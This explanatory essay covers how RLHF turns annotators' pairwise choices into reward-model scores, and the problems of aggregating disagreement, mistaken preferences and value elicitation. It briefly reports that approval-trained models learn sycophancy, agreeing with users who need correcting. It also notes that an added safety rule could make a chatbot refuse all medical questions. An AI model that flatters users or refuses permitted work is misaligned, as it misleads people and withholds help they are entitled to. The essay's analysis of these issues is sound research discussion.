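AI companies train chatbots using the same Bradley-Terry model that the kidney researchers used to turn people's choices between patients into scores. A company first trains a language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. It then asks *annotators*, people who rate or compare the program's outputs, which of two answers to the same question is better. It uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a second program that gives any answer a numerical score, and adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Researchers call this process *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. A reward model's scores can affect every answer a chatbot gives, whereas the kidney scores were used only to break ties.

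### From comparisons to scores

Suppose answer A's score is higher than answer B's by a gap *g*. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that a randomly chosen annotator will prefer A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. (This is the formula from the kidney study, with the logarithms of the patients' scores in place of the scores themselves.)

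The company fits the scores by minimizing the total penalty across all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where *g* is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. It is about 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead and about 2.13 if it is two points behind.

If 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the total penalty is 70 × ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ) + 30 × ln(1 + eᵍ). It is lowest when the predicted probability of choosing A, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ), equals the actual share, 0.7, which gives *g* = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

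Very different situations can produce this gap. All hundred annotators might be unsure, with each choosing A seven times out of ten. Or 70 might firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, because they want different things from a chatbot. Or the 30 might have misread the answers. The company could find out whether people are unsure by asking them the same question several times, as the kidney researchers did. But that wouldn't show whether the 30 who always choose B are mistaken, because people can make the same mistake every time. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, applies to annotators too.

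The final stage of training can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-unanimity in the model's answers. In Halpern and colleagues' formula for the ideal result, training multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to the power of its score times a strength β, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model can give only A or B and starts out giving them equally often. With β = 1, it would end up giving A 70% of the time, which matches the annotators. With β = 5, the odds would be (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so users would get B only about once in seventy conversations. This is an improvement if the 30 annotators who preferred B were mistaken, but if they just wanted something different, their preference now has almost no effect on the answers users get.

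### What the scores leave out

Suppose 60 annotators would each gain 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while the other 40 would each gain 3 from B and nothing from A. Each chooses the answer that is better for them, and the company doesn't record who belongs to which group. A wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, so it scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. But the total gain would be 60 from A and 120 from B.

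Someone might still defend A by arguing that the majority should decide or that we can't compare one person's gains with another's. But the company hasn't considered either argument. It has followed the majority because the comparisons don't show how much anyone would gain.

With more than two answers, the fitted scores don't always follow the majority either, because under ideal conditions they match Borda's ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, this result goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell stated it for RLHF in 2023, and it holds even when annotators differ in ways that the data don't record.

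When the total penalty is at its lowest, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival. So the answers that win more often, which Borda's rule also ranks higher, must have higher scores.

Suppose a chatbot produces a blunt answer A and a tactful answer B. Of a hundred annotators, 55 prefer A and 45 prefer B, so A scores higher. Now suppose the chatbot also produces C, a clumsier version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, the 55 still prefer A to both, and the 45 prefer both to A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 72.5% (the average of 45% and 100%), and C wins 22.5%. B now has the highest score, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

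Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity to near-copies as a serious problem for chatbots, because a language model can paraphrase one answer any number of times. They also report the classic criticism that Borda's rule can favour bland answers that few people dislike over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

Many developers first replace each split among annotators with the majority's choice, which discards the difference between a 51% majority and a 99% one. The scores then rank answers by how many comparisons they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first again. Using only the majority's choice determines here whether the chatbot will be blunt or tactful, though the developers might describe it as cleaning the data.

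These results assume that the company knows how annotators would split on every pair of answers and can give each answer any score. In practice, it has comparisons for only a small fraction of possible answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate from them, which adds errors to the problems already described.

### What annotators are for

A company needs to know why it asked annotators to choose before it can decide what to do about the 30 who chose B. Researchers rarely discuss such reasons. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The first figure is approximate, since pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

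Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons to ask annotators for their judgments. On the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the *evidence* model, their answers are evidence about something else, such as whether a claim is true or whether most people would find a joke offensive. On the *authority* model, a representative group of annotators has some right to decide how the system behaves, whether or not their answers are correct. Designers of cars and kidney exchanges can treat recorded choices in similar ways, except that the extension model leaves the final decision to the designers.

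Each model has consequences for how a company should choose annotators, check their work and combine their answers.

| Purpose of asking | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' views | People likely to answer as the designers would | Compare their answers with the designers' or with each other's | Usually take one answer and treat disagreement as noise |
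| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See how far they agree with each other | A majority answer may be enough, for the reasons behind Condorcet's theorem |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement | Choose a fair rule, perhaps starting from majority rule |

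The same 30 annotators can therefore be described as imitating the designers badly, giving weak evidence against A, representing three-tenths of public opinion, or losing a vote. Only the first two descriptions give the company a reason to remove them if they keep disagreeing with the other annotators.

Coyne finds the extension model in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They compared prospective annotators' answers with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. In a paper published the same year, Anthropic's researchers instead let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement. They hoped to benefit from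 the wisdom of the crowd, which Coyne takes as a sign of the evidence model.

This reading of the Anthropic paper is plausible, but others are possible. The researchers also said that they wanted to test training techniques, not to define the two words. That aim may not require a view about what the annotators' answers represent.

Coyne also finds features that don't fit. OpenAI's researchers tested whether applicants could recognise speech that would be sensitive for various groups, a skill that matters more if annotators are supplying evidence than if they are copying the designers. Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with annotators in a chat channel, which made the annotators' judgments less independent. He also sees a problem with the instructions. OpenAI told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but an annotator might apply company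 policy, her own standards or what she took to be the public's. If annotators chose differently, their answers would disagree partly because they were answering different questions.

A mismatch can also mislead the public. If a company says ordinary people decided how its chatbot behaves, but removed everyone who disagreed with its staff, it may seem less responsible for the results than it is. One objection to the authority model is that annotators can't have authority over a company that hires them and chooses their questions. Coyne answers that organisations often create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. This seems right in principle, but a government usually can't abolish an agency as easily as a company can stop asking annotators.

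Coyne recommends separating the questions and using a different model for each. Judging whether a dose of medicine is safe requires evidence about the facts, while judging whether a phrase is offensive requires evidence about the community's views. The company may choose the chatbot's tone. He would give a representative group authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a factual question, but declining to answer it raises an issue of democratic legitimacy.

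To sort questions in this way, someone must first decide whether each has a right answer that doesn't depend on what people think, which Coyne calls effectively a metaethical question. For example, Parfit might say there is such an answer to whether a chatbot should encourage Hannah to work fewer hours, in which case annotators' views are at most evidence of it. Street would say the answer depends on Hannah's own attitudes, so annotators' views would matter only if they helped the chatbot predict hers. A company can apply Coyne's scheme only after it has decided between such views.

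### When annotators reward errors

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, compared what people say they want with some of the answers they chose. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave and then talked with several models. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, and no other quality reached 25%.

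The researchers checked the facts in 50 of the conversations. Only 12 of the responses they examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most errors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that users can unknowingly make a model less truthful in this way.

Two cases don't show how often this happens, and the study doesn't report whether those two users had asked for truthfulness. The dataset also dates from 2024, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models. But the conversations illustrate how much users' judgments of answers depend on what they know. One user, an expert on Italian comics, questioned a model until it made something up, and he noticed. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda.

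Flattery is a related problem. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), which argues against training AI on aggregated preferences, cites studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that models trained for approval learn to agree with users even when the users need correcting. The paper adds that annotators without expertise may judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length, so a legal answer can score well because it sounds like something a lawyer would write. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that making a model warmer also made it less accurate. Many people want a chatbot to be both friendly and truthful, and those preferences could conflict.

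Someone who chooses a flattering answer isn't necessarily mistaken. Suppose a hundred annotators compare an accurate but blunt answer, A, with a flattering answer, B, that contains a false claim. Seventy choose B, so B scores higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Researchers then point out the false claim and ask again. Fifty of the 70 switch to A, and the other 20 still choose B. A now has 80 votes and scores higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

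The 50 made a mistake the first time by Bernheim's definition, provided they switched because of what they had learned and not to please the researchers. The other 20 know about the false claim and still prefer B. Perhaps they care more about encouragement than about accuracy on that point. A company that also disregards their preference is applying its own standard of value.

The correction also depends on somebody knowing that the claim was false. As chatbots give more answers on subjects that annotators don't understand, comparing two answers will reveal less, and companies will need experts or test results to find the errors.

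### Counting the comparisons differently

One response is to keep the annotators' choices but change the rule that combines them. Halpern and colleagues discuss *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on pairwise preferences without first turning them into scores. The model is trained to answer in a way that no alternative would beat more than half the time. In the example with the clumsy paraphrase, it would give the blunt answer A, since 55 of the hundred annotators prefer A to either rival. If majority preferences formed a cycle, the model would have to choose among answers at random.

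Other rules try to protect minorities. In 2022 Gordon and colleagues proposed *jury learning*, which models each annotator separately and lets a developer choose which groups should decide and in what proportions. In 2024 Ramesh and colleagues proposed giving priority in training to the groups whose preferences a model fits worst. Coyne classes both proposals with the authority model because they concern who gets a say.

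In the earlier example, 60 people gain 1 from A and 40 people gain 3 from B. If a developer wants the worse-off group to gain as much as possible, the chatbot should give A three-quarters of the time. Everyone then gains 0.75 on average, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. Always giving B would produce a higher average gain, 1.2, but 60 people would get nothing. To work this out, the developer needs to know the groups and the sizes of their gains, and choices between two answers don't reveal either.

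Such aggregation rules come with a stated standard for the procedure, for example that near-copies of an option shouldn't affect the result or that no group should always lose. Whoever picks the rule sets the standard, and Arrow's theorem limits how many attractive requirements a rule can meet at once. None of these requirements distinguishes a mistaken annotator from one with unusual tastes. If the group whose ratings the model fits worst believes that vaccines are dangerous, a rule designed to protect minorities will give that false belief more influence.

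### Asking for reasons

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that an AI system should aim to match people's preferences. As Smart and colleagues explain, Zhi-Xuan's group questions whether preferences represent values adequately and whether being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. The group suggests, among other things, asking what someone would prefer if one of her beliefs turned out to be false. A developer could ask Ruth how she would rank the two health programmes if early detection often changed nothing. The developer would then learn how her ranking depends on her belief about early detection before anyone establishes whether that belief is true.

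Kazeev and Phan call this a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still affect their answers and accuracy still depends on what people prefer. The second objection is a little unfair. Ruth is only saying what she would want if the belief were false, and the developer can use a medical trial to find out whether it is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate the standards for how AI systems behave, though somebody must first decide who has a stake. Kazeev and Phan object that if the parties accept bribery or discrimination, they may agree on standards that endorse it. Defenders of this approach can answer that a good agreement must be justifiable to everyone, including the people it would harm. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which Zhi-Xuan co-authored, describes theories that look for principles no one could reasonably reject.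 This test would rule out some bad bargains, but it relies on a standard of what is reasonable, and the parties may disagree about that too.

The same paper recommends giving AI systems a structured account of what people value and why. A ranking doesn't include reasons, so one that puts career ahead of relationships looks the same whether the person is ambitious or is giving in to pressure from others. The goal is for systems to distinguish lasting values from habits, slogans and addictions without deciding in advance which values are best.

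Its main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant may begin by saying that ChatGPT should tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. The interviewing chatbot then asks what he would pay attention to in making the choice. He might mention whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience, or whether she could connect the decision to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judge whether following one of these values instead of another would make a person wiser in that situation, and the researchers combine the judgments into a network used to rank the values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their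 own value did not win.

This method is an attractive way of looking beyond slogans, but the interviewer has to apply a standard. The researchers define values as criteria for choice that aren't merely instrumental, and they filter out ideological preferences. The man who cited the Bible may feel that they have replaced his view with a milder one. If he believes abortion is wrong, he holds a moral view about the choice itself, which advice to talk to a mentor doesn't express.

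The participants set another standard when they decide what would make someone wiser. Nobody asks them to define wisdom, so in Chisholm's terms they are particularists. That may work well where people's judgments agree, but the 89% agreed that the method was fair, not that the winning values were right. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes structured approaches as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

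### A floor that preferences cannot override

Kazeev and Phan want developers to state a minimum standard that annotators' ratings can't override. Under this standard, an AI system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If it can't help within those limits, it should refuse. Once it meets this standard, it can adapt to local customs and to people's differing values.

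They choose these four because a developer can check each against something other than approval:

- accuracy, against the facts and the results of forecasts;
- competence, against outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers;
- honesty, by testing whether the model's stated confidence matches the probabilities it computes internally;
- lawfulness, against how predictably and impartially institutions apply their rules.

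The limits matter most when breaking them would help. A patient might take her medicine more reliably if a chatbot exaggerated how well it works, so a developer who trained the chatbot only on patients' recovery could end up teaching it to lie. Kazeev and Phan forbid the exaggeration even though it would help the patient. They would let a chatbot draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They would also let a company leave something out when the law requires it, if the company discloses the practice, but not state a falsehood, even when the law requires that.

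The floor would correct many errors like Ruth's, regardless of how many people share them. It gives no reason to correct Owen, who has his facts right. Kazeev and Phan leave genuine trade-offs between values to the people concerned, and they say that the user's goal determines which outcome counts as success. If Leo asks a chatbot how to keep his afternoons free, competent advice will help him do so, whatever Hannah thinks of his priorities.

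Critics say that the floor reflects a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within a tradition, but reply that each of its parts tracks something outside public opinion. Their reply is strongest for accuracy, because a forecast can show that a chatbot was wrong about the weather, regardless of anyone's culture. Such a check can't show that accuracy should take priority over kindness when a dying man asks about his chances.

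The floor may also permit more than Kazeev and Phan want. They argue for it partly by listing widely held views that AI companies reject, such as the belief of about 30% of adults worldwide that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Yet physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a legal system could apply even a harsh or discriminatory law predictably and impartially. A chatbot could cite evidence that hitting children harms their health and development, which would give a parent who wants a healthy child a reason not to do it. But if a parent values obedience for its own sake, it isn't clear which of the four requirements he violates. To exclude his view, a developer would have to add a moral standard, as Harsanyi did to exclude malicious preferences.

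Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of the floor with their reasons for it, so that communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. Developers would still set the standard at first, with help from the organisations that already test and audit AI models. Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that this is undemocratic by pointing out that majorities have often been wrong, which is true but doesn't show that developers should decide instead.

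### Written principles

Anthropic introduced a method called *constitutional AI* in 2022. People set the standard by writing a list of principles, and a language model uses the list to compare answers in place of human annotators. Coyne observes that the designers' views enter through the principles, while the model's interpretation of the words comes from its training text. The resulting verdicts may reflect moral argument in that text, common opinion, or both.

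Outsiders can argue with a company's published principles more easily than with the numbers inside a reward model. However, *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that written principles alone leave too much undecided. Suppose a chatbot is told to help users, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could help her pass by giving her the answers, or help her learn by refusing or by explaining the ideas. Adding "be safe" after something goes wrong may make the chatbot too cautious elsewhere. For example, it might refuse all medical questions.

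The German commission's rules for self-driving cars were incomplete in a similar way. A chatbot's designers could add worked examples to the principles, which would help with ordinary exams, but somebody would still have to judge which example a new case resembles.

In *collective constitutional AI*, members of the public choose the principles. This gives the standard a better claim to authority, at least over the public that took part. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale could find only one such effort, and its participants were all US citizens. The public can also choose principles that are hard to apply, such as "The AI should be fun".

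In 2024, Findeis and colleagues proposed using a language model to extract principles from annotators' choices. If annotators have been rewarding flattery, one of the principles might be "agree with the user". Extracting it wouldn't correct their mistake, but most people who read it would probably reject it, including some of the annotators whose choices produced it.

People can also agree on a principle and mean different things by it. Among those who asked for truthfulness in PRISM, some wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted facts that other people find unwelcome. Suppose two of them vote for the principle "be truthful", and a chatbot then tells them both that COVID vaccines are safe, citing medical authorities. One may think it followed the principle, while the other may think it repeated propaganda. A more precise principle could be "follow the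 best available evidence", but the second voter might not have voted for that.
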